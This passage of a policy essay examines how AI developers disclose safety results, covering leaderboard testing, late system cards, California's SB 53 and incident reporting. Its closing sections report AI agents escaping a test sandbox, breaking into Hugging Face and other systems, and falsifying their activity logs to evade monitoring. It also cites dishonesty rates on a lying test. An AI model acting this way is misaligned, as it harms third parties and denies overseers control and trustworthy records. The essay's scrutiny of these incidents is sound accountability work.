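In that experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

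LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was just noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes its best score takes advantage of this noise. LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Its simulation put the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they describe them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

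*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's statistical note, explains much of the difference. The researchers' simulation included versions that differed in quality. If a developer tests ten different models and releases the best one, its customers get a better model, and most of the increase in score is deserved. Only the part due to luck is misleading, and it shrinks as more people vote.

This defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to voters, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what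 to do*).

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the ranking. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

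LMArena then changed some of its rules. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), labels the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. If luck added 20 points to a score based on 2,000 private votes, another 2,000 votes after release would cut the excess to about 10 points. A developer that shows a model on the site before its public release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one shown.

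Developers are still allowed to test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like, although Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently. LMArena said it was planning improvements as a result of its discussions with them, so outside scrutiny almost certainly caused the changes to the ranking's rules, but the developers' private scores remain unpublished.

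### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Delaying publication can also keep unfavourable facts from people deciding whether to use a model. In 2025, three developers released prominent models without a system card.

| Model | Public release | First system card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16, with detailed results on April 28 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
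| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for its major new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, an early objection, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. But the passages critics quoted from these promises set no deadline, so whether Google broke them depends on how late a report can be and still count.

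On April 2, Google told reporters that a safety report on its latest AI model was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, a Google executive said the model was only an "experimental" release and would get its model card when the production version launched. According to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all its free users by then.

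The first card was short. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google denied breaking its commitments. Twelve days later, Google added a 17-page document with results for specific dangers. The model had become significantly better at hacking, though Google judged that this was not yet dangerous. A longer technical report followed in late June.

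Criticism may have led Google to publish the first card sooner, while the model was still a "preview" rather than at the production launch. But Google had already told reporters a card was coming, and it announced the later reports in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

Scrutiny had a clearer effect in August. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaching its pledges and asked it to name the outside organisations that had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google had earlier avoided questions about whether any government had tested it. In reply to a direct question, Google now told TIME that the testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute and three private groups, and admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. No reporting schedule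 would have produced these facts.

OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not publish a card for GPT-4.1 at all. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025), the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did beat it on many tests. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose card had identified some risks. They added that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI decided for itself whether the reporting rule applied, much as a European company does in a materiality assessment.

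When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a web page for publishing its safety test results more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Earlier criticism may have contributed to the launch of the page, but OpenAI still held that GPT-4.1 didn't need a full report. It reported more broadly on its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* focuses on two main versions and puts tests of the others in an appendix.

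Some of the sharpest criticism of xAI came from its competitors' employees. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release of Grok 4 without safety documentation "reckless", and Futurism quotes similar complaints from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI did not answer questions about whether a model card existed. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, then said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. In Dye's model, outsiders' doubt about whether managers have information protects those who stay silent. Hendrycks's statement removed that doubt, because outsiders now knew that xAI had results.

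xAI published a card six weeks after the release. Outside pressure is a plausible cause, but xAI also published its overdue safety framework at about the same time, and new European duties for AI developers had begun to apply that month. The late card attracted less notice than its absence had. TIME was still reporting on August 29 that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4.

### Reports since then

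All three developers have since published system cards for their main models. xAI issued cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026, and later for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. It is hard to attribute this practice to critics, because xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with California's transparency law, which took effect in January 2026.

When Google promised a detailed report only "once per model family", Bankston worried that it would stop reporting on individual models. By August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed separate cards even for small models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although a separate card does not necessarily include results from new tests for dangers.

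A card can also describe the wrong model. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a system for difficult reasoning problems, and referred to its predecessor's safety evaluation. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that people seem to have used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. When asked, Google said that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Users could not check this until the new card appeared.

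### What system cards leave out

The amount of detail developers publish varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations over 16 pages of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, but found none for DeepSeek's R1.

Even a long list of results can be hard to interpret if the developer doesn't explain its methods. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. They also found that developers often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests.

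xAI's card for Grok 4 shows why repeating a test matters. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests in xAI's own collection, even when users tried to trick it. About a week after the card came out, the writer of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, found that Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. xAI's figure may be accurate for its own requests, but outsiders can't see them to judge whether they resemble real ones.

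The same problem is common among models with public weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information. But many cards only warned that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation, so demand from users doesn't seem to push developers to write more. The study mostly counted safety-related keywords, a crude measure, and didn't cover closed models such as GPT or Claude.

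In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi closely read cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Samadi checked whether they connected each measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and finally to the risk that remained. Where a connection is missing, readers learn what the company concluded but can't fully check its reasoning. The study is one person's reading of a handful of documents, so it can't show how common these gaps are.

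Readers also need to know which version of a model the developer tested, since training or safeguards may change before release. The Future of Life Institute's later edition recorded that some developers had run their final safety tests on the released version, while others didn't say whether they had. xAI's Grok 4 card describes the version available in August, with safeguards that the AI Lab Watch post says were missing in July, so it gives little idea of how safe the model was during its first six weeks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is clearer because it states that results are for the final version unless otherwise noted.

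Outside testers' findings are often missing too. The AI Agent Index notes that Google mentioned outside testers of its Gemini app without naming them. xAI's card first said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Grok 4's hacking abilities, but xAI removed the institute's name a day or two later without announcing the change, according to the AI Lab Watch post. xAI kept the reassuring conclusion that "third-party testing" had found the model weaker than a human professional. The institute may have asked xAI to remove its name, but the removal meant that the card no longer told readers which testers they could ask about the claim.

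Nobody has measured how many unfavourable results AI developers never publish. Boiral could compare mining companies' reports with news stories and government records of spills, but there is no such public record of an AI developer's internal tests. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private model versions only because members of the public were voting on them. Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting evaluations, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026). These would make some omissions easier to see.

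### Unfavourable results that developers published

Developers do publish some results that make them look bad. xAI's August model card reported that Grok 4 contradicted its own apparent beliefs in 43% of cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. xAI's new safety framework required a rate below 50%. Within a week or so, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for the company's next model. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that it was less capable and that people would use it for coding rather than as a general assistant. The company published the rate but didn't openly acknowledge that it had broken its own rule.

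xAI also reported in the Grok 4 card that the model went along with 14% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a published test in which a model can use software tools to carry out such tasks. That is much worse than the 1% figure for harmful requests from xAI's own collection.

Some developers make admissions about a model as a whole rather than a single score. Wan and colleagues report that several developers said they needed safeguards to reduce their models' biological risks enough to release them.

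Fear of being found out could explain part of this openness. MASK and AgentHarm are published tests, so outsiders can run them on a released model and expose a developer that hides a bad score. The 43% result was also below xAI's new limit, so the company could present it as a pass.

The 71.9% figure had no such advantage. But xAI had just made the MASK rate a condition of release, so readers would probably have noticed if the next card had left it out, and might have assumed the worst. A developer that names a measure in advance is less free to omit the result later.

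Some results raise safety concerns but also make a model look capable. xAI reports in its model card that Grok 4 scored 60–71% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22.1% for human experts. This could worry readers concerned about biological weapons and impress those choosing a model for research. Heavy polluters have no comparable reason to advertise their discharges.

Professional norms probably also matter. Marks and Barak criticised xAI by comparing its disclosures with what other leading laboratories normally publish. Researchers who write system cards know that colleagues elsewhere will read them and may object to a missing test even when customers don't notice. Legal duties could also encourage fuller reports, though California's law was not yet in force when xAI published these figures.

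Critics objected to the missing Grok 4 card before xAI published any of these figures, so their criticism may have prompted the reports. It is less likely to explain why the reports included the MASK results, because Marks only wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. The parliamentarians, by contrast, had asked Google specifically for the names of its testers.

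## California's AI transparency law and OpenAI's two safety frameworks

In 2025 Google and xAI released prominent models weeks before publishing system cards for them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report on each new one by the day they release it.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a developer can't exempt a model by deciding that it isn't "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders may not know which models exceed the threshold, because the largest developers keep secret how much computation they use for training.

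The law's strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside testers and how they protect model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name any tests, but it requires each company to follow the framework it writes. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

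The report on each model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading control. A system card can serve as the report. Developers must also report on "substantially modified" models, but each describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

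SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the law lists "misleading" separately from "false", it may cover true statements that leave out something important. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

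### What the public sees and what regulators see

| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year |
| Report on a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
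| Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually within 15 days |

The public can't use California's public records law to obtain the confidential documents. In the published ones, a developer may black out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Readers then know that the company is withholding something, as they do when a company gives its reasons for omitting figures under GRI. They don't get this warning if the company writes a summary with little detail.

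California's SB 53 doesn't require a public report on models that a developer is still testing. In August 2026, after two of its unreleased models had hacked another company, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation too. The request covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

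New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which The Next Web says have stronger requirements. New York's law also requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. SB 53 gives the state only some of that power because it doesn't require outside audits.

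Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, more information goes only to regulators. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but need to publish only summaries, and only where these help manage the risks.

OpenAI (2025) had urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That proposal could have left Californians with only the summaries. The enacted law allows only federal substitutes, and only for incident reporting.

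### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for managing severe dangers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

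In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the Midas Project had misread a passage whose wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process and, according to indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, hadn't shown such autonomy.

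OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Model Republic, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings.

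OpenAI explained its reading in the model's system card, so it didn't hide the issue. But it clarified the rule while applying it, instead of amending the framework and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Even if the wording was ambiguous, that may not be a complete defence, because the statute's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a company's failure to follow its own framework.

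### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. It is also OpenAI's public summary under the European code.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | Meeting legal requirements in California and Europe |
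| Highest level for cyber risk | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Loss of control | Not assessed, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Used to rate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in their system cards | Yes | No |

The newer framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that it commits OpenAI to assigning every new model a tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law.

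OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It told Fortune that it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, and the newer document explained how those practices align with particular legal requirements.

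This reply treats the newer framework as a guide to existing practices. But OpenAI calls it "our Frontier AI Framework" for California, and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with that framework and publish the results of assessments made under it. OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it did so for GPT-6 Astra, it should have had results to summarise.

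However, the wording gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it says that results go into a model report, but not that the report will list a tier for every category. It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A report that lists no manipulation tier is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

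Readers also lose little from the missing tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI published an unfavourable result under the Preparedness Framework, rating GPT-6 Astra "critical", which means the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. Tier 3 describes much the same ability.

The loss-of-control tier is the most serious omission, because readers can't infer it from a rating in the other framework. Tier 2 would mean a model could reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Readers don't know whether OpenAI assigned a tier and withheld it, decided a tier wasn't practicable, or never made the assessment. As in Dye's model, they can't tell whether the company is hiding bad news or has none.

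### The state's response

Neither complaint seems to have led to a public finding or penalty under SB 53. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

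The state has instead pursued OpenAI over the hacking. The California Attorney General's Office announced a demand for information at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California sued on November 16. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 in the case, because unfair competition law lets it sue over breaches of other statutes. The older laws also let the state ask for a court order to stop dangerous tests, whereas SB 53 provides for fines.

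Some of the allegations closely resemble what SB 53 forbids. The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to get information that the company doesn't want to release.

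An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The lawsuit may eventually settle what OpenAI owed the public during testing, but not necessarily whether the system cards should have included the missing tiers.

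### Other thresholds that companies read narrowly

xAI's rule that a model must lie less than 50% of the time on the MASK test left little room for interpretation, but the company still made an exception for Grok Code Fast 1 because people would use it for coding. Model Republic argues that dishonesty may matter more in such a model, since coding models often carry out tasks by themselves.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit. Tuning a model until it passes would produce a score like this, but so could chance. More scores just below the limit would make tuning a more likely explanation. xAI released both models before SB 53 took effect, so these cases show how a company treats a voluntary threshold.

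Google relied on an older model's safety evaluation for its Deep Think update. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test doesn't measure danger, but such a large jump seems to be a material increase in performance. Google later mentioned additional safety tests, which would satisfy a promise to evaluate but wouldn't give the public any results.

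### Why a binding promise may become a vaguer one

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A simple example shows why it may make a promise vague instead of dropping it. Suppose a precise promise to test for loss of control earns the company 10 units of goodwill but carries a 20% chance that someone will prove the company broke it. A vague promise earns 8 units and carries a 2% chance of a proven breach.

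| Cost of a proven breach | Value of the precise promise | Value of the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.6 |

The developer prefers the vague promise once the loss from a breach exceeds about 11 units, and it would stop promising anything only if the loss exceeded 400. Between those two points, readers get less information, and an outside critic finds it much harder to prove that the developer broke its word.

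The fine itself is probably too small to have this effect. Model Republic argues that a maximum of $1 million per violation does little to deter OpenAI, which it says is valued at $730 billion. If a fine that small can't make a company keep its promises, it is unlikely to make the company weaken them. Bad publicity, lawsuits under other laws and an official finding that the company broke the law are more likely reasons for its lawyers to prefer cautious wording.

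Anthropic followed the same pattern. It once said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Model Republic, this framework defines risk tiers but doesn't bind Anthropic to specific safeguards at each one. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could change it without changing its legal commitments.

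Two months into the law's first year, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law is a weak explanation for this, since the promise wasn't in the document Anthropic had written for California. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies when they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost.

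Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict promises created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force an expensive slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Still, a precise promise can put pressure on a company's test results as well as on its decision to publish them.

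OpenAI's newer framework is partly a counterexample, because it covers loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including a model's escape from control, and the European code also requires signatories to consider loss of control. The law therefore seems to have widened the range of subjects on which OpenAI makes promises, though much of the framework's language is loose. For example, OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and reserves the right to change most of its loss-of-control tiers substantially.

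A company can also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to develop with the science and may go further than the law requires. If every statement in such a document created a legal duty, the company might remove its most ambitious commitments. Keeping two documents becomes misleading when a company gets public credit for the more ambitious one but accepts legal responsibility only for the other.

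Model Republic concludes that outside audits wouldn't be enough, because a company could easily pass an audit against weak rules it wrote itself. It points to financial accounting, where a government regulator supervises the independent board that writes the standards. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. The environmental standards support both concerns to some extent. European companies follow rules that others wrote but still decide which subjects are material, and officials have already rewritten those rules once.

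### Consumer protection and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in 2026 into possible deceptive practices by AI companies. Under its long-standing policy, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a fact that matters to their choices. This policy comes close to banning selective disclosure, and it applies to advertisements and blog posts as well as safety frameworks. But it protects people as consumers, and a withheld result about biological weapons could matter greatly to the public without affecting anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot.

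Anthropic took on duties to investors when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company offering shares must describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out material facts that the law requires. After the offering, it must keep reporting to investors, but a safety problem is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A danger to other people may not be material unless it could also cost the company money. Google's parent company was already subject to these rules when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card.

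Securities law also treats half-truths more harshly than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors merely by saying nothing, but it can by making a statement that is misleading without the omitted fact. A developer that published five reassuring safety tests and hid a sixth could therefore face more legal risk than one that published none. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist likewise punishes companies for partial disclosure, and some respond by disclosing nothing. SB 53 makes silence harder for large developers by requiring them to publish a report with every new frontier model.

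## What AI developers disclose about safety incidents

Readers can notice when the report on a new model is missing, but safety incidents follow no schedule, so nobody expects an incident report by a particular date.

Suppose a developer's models fail a certain safety test 30% of the time, and the developer publishes every pass but only half of the failures. If readers know that it ran the test, a missing result can only mean a failure. Now suppose the developer has a serious incident in 30% of quarters and announces half of these incidents. It hides an incident in 15% of quarters and has nothing to announce in 70%. After a silent quarter, the chance that it is hiding an incident is therefore 15/85, or about 18%, and readers can't distinguish it from a developer that had no incident.

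In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape days later. Meta may have been hiding the incident, or it may not have looked for one until then.

### The Hugging Face incident

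That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and on July 16 it announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

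Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. On July 28 OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on other online services during the incident and a few more during other tests. The next day it said that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would publish an independent assessment. These calls may have sped up the additions, but OpenAI had already promised more details in its first announcement.

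OpenAI also said it was privately notifying the owners of the affected services, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, the public would still have known about the break-in, though perhaps not who was behind it. Other incidents had fewer outside witnesses. According to Mission Local, a Reuters investigation in September tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's agents also took control of critical systems inside the company.

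| Incident | Who outside OpenAI could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it first |
| Use of accounts on four other services | The services or account holders, if they noticed |
| Hijacking of a German website | The website's operator, or reporters |
| Takeover of OpenAI's own systems | Probably nobody, unless an employee told them |

Accounts of the same incident can also leave different impressions. OpenAI said the July incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's would think the incident was less harmful than it was.

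It is also unclear who noticed the problem. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering unusual activity. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both accounts could be true if the team saw something odd without realising that models had escaped.

METR and Redwood Research published their assessment in late August, but OpenAI had limited its scope. The assessment covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought they had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. An independent report can therefore be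 accurate and still omit the facts that would most embarrass a company's managers.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

On September 16, OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that its models had shown over the previous six months. It published them with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or decide that an incident doesn't qualify.

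Two months later, California's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed something outsiders rarely learn, which is how many incidents a developer knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them, about a third at most, to the public.

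How much the undisclosed two thirds matter depends on which incidents OpenAI disclosed. If the 27 disclosed incidents include all the worst cases, OpenAI has disclosed most of the harm, and the others may be brief escapes that affected nobody. If it mainly disclosed cases that outsiders already knew about, the others could be just as serious. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but the state says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

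*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit from CNBC. In the reply, OpenAI lists what it has done since July: it published a technical report, commissioned the independent one, notified affected organisations and created the disclosure framework. Several of these disclosures go beyond what SB 53 requires, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the reply why so many incidents remain unpublished.

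Incident counts are also a poor way to compare developers, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that barely monitors them.

### Why California's law reportedly did not apply

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, as AGORA reproduces it, covers four kinds:

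- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three clearly don't fit, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's catastrophic level. The fourth doesn't require injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reports that the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring.

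OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the incident, though the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke before METR's findings came out. In September, the office still defended the law's narrow scope, saying it was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it wouldn't cover agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems, and outsiders are least likely to discover those incidents. However, the company separately asked for stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's internal security.

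State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits, which Calvin thinks could have helped prevent such incidents. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

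### Who receives incident reports

New York's RAISE Act, which Ziosi says SB 53 inspired, is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers much less time to report incidents than SB 53 does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
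|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Similar to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
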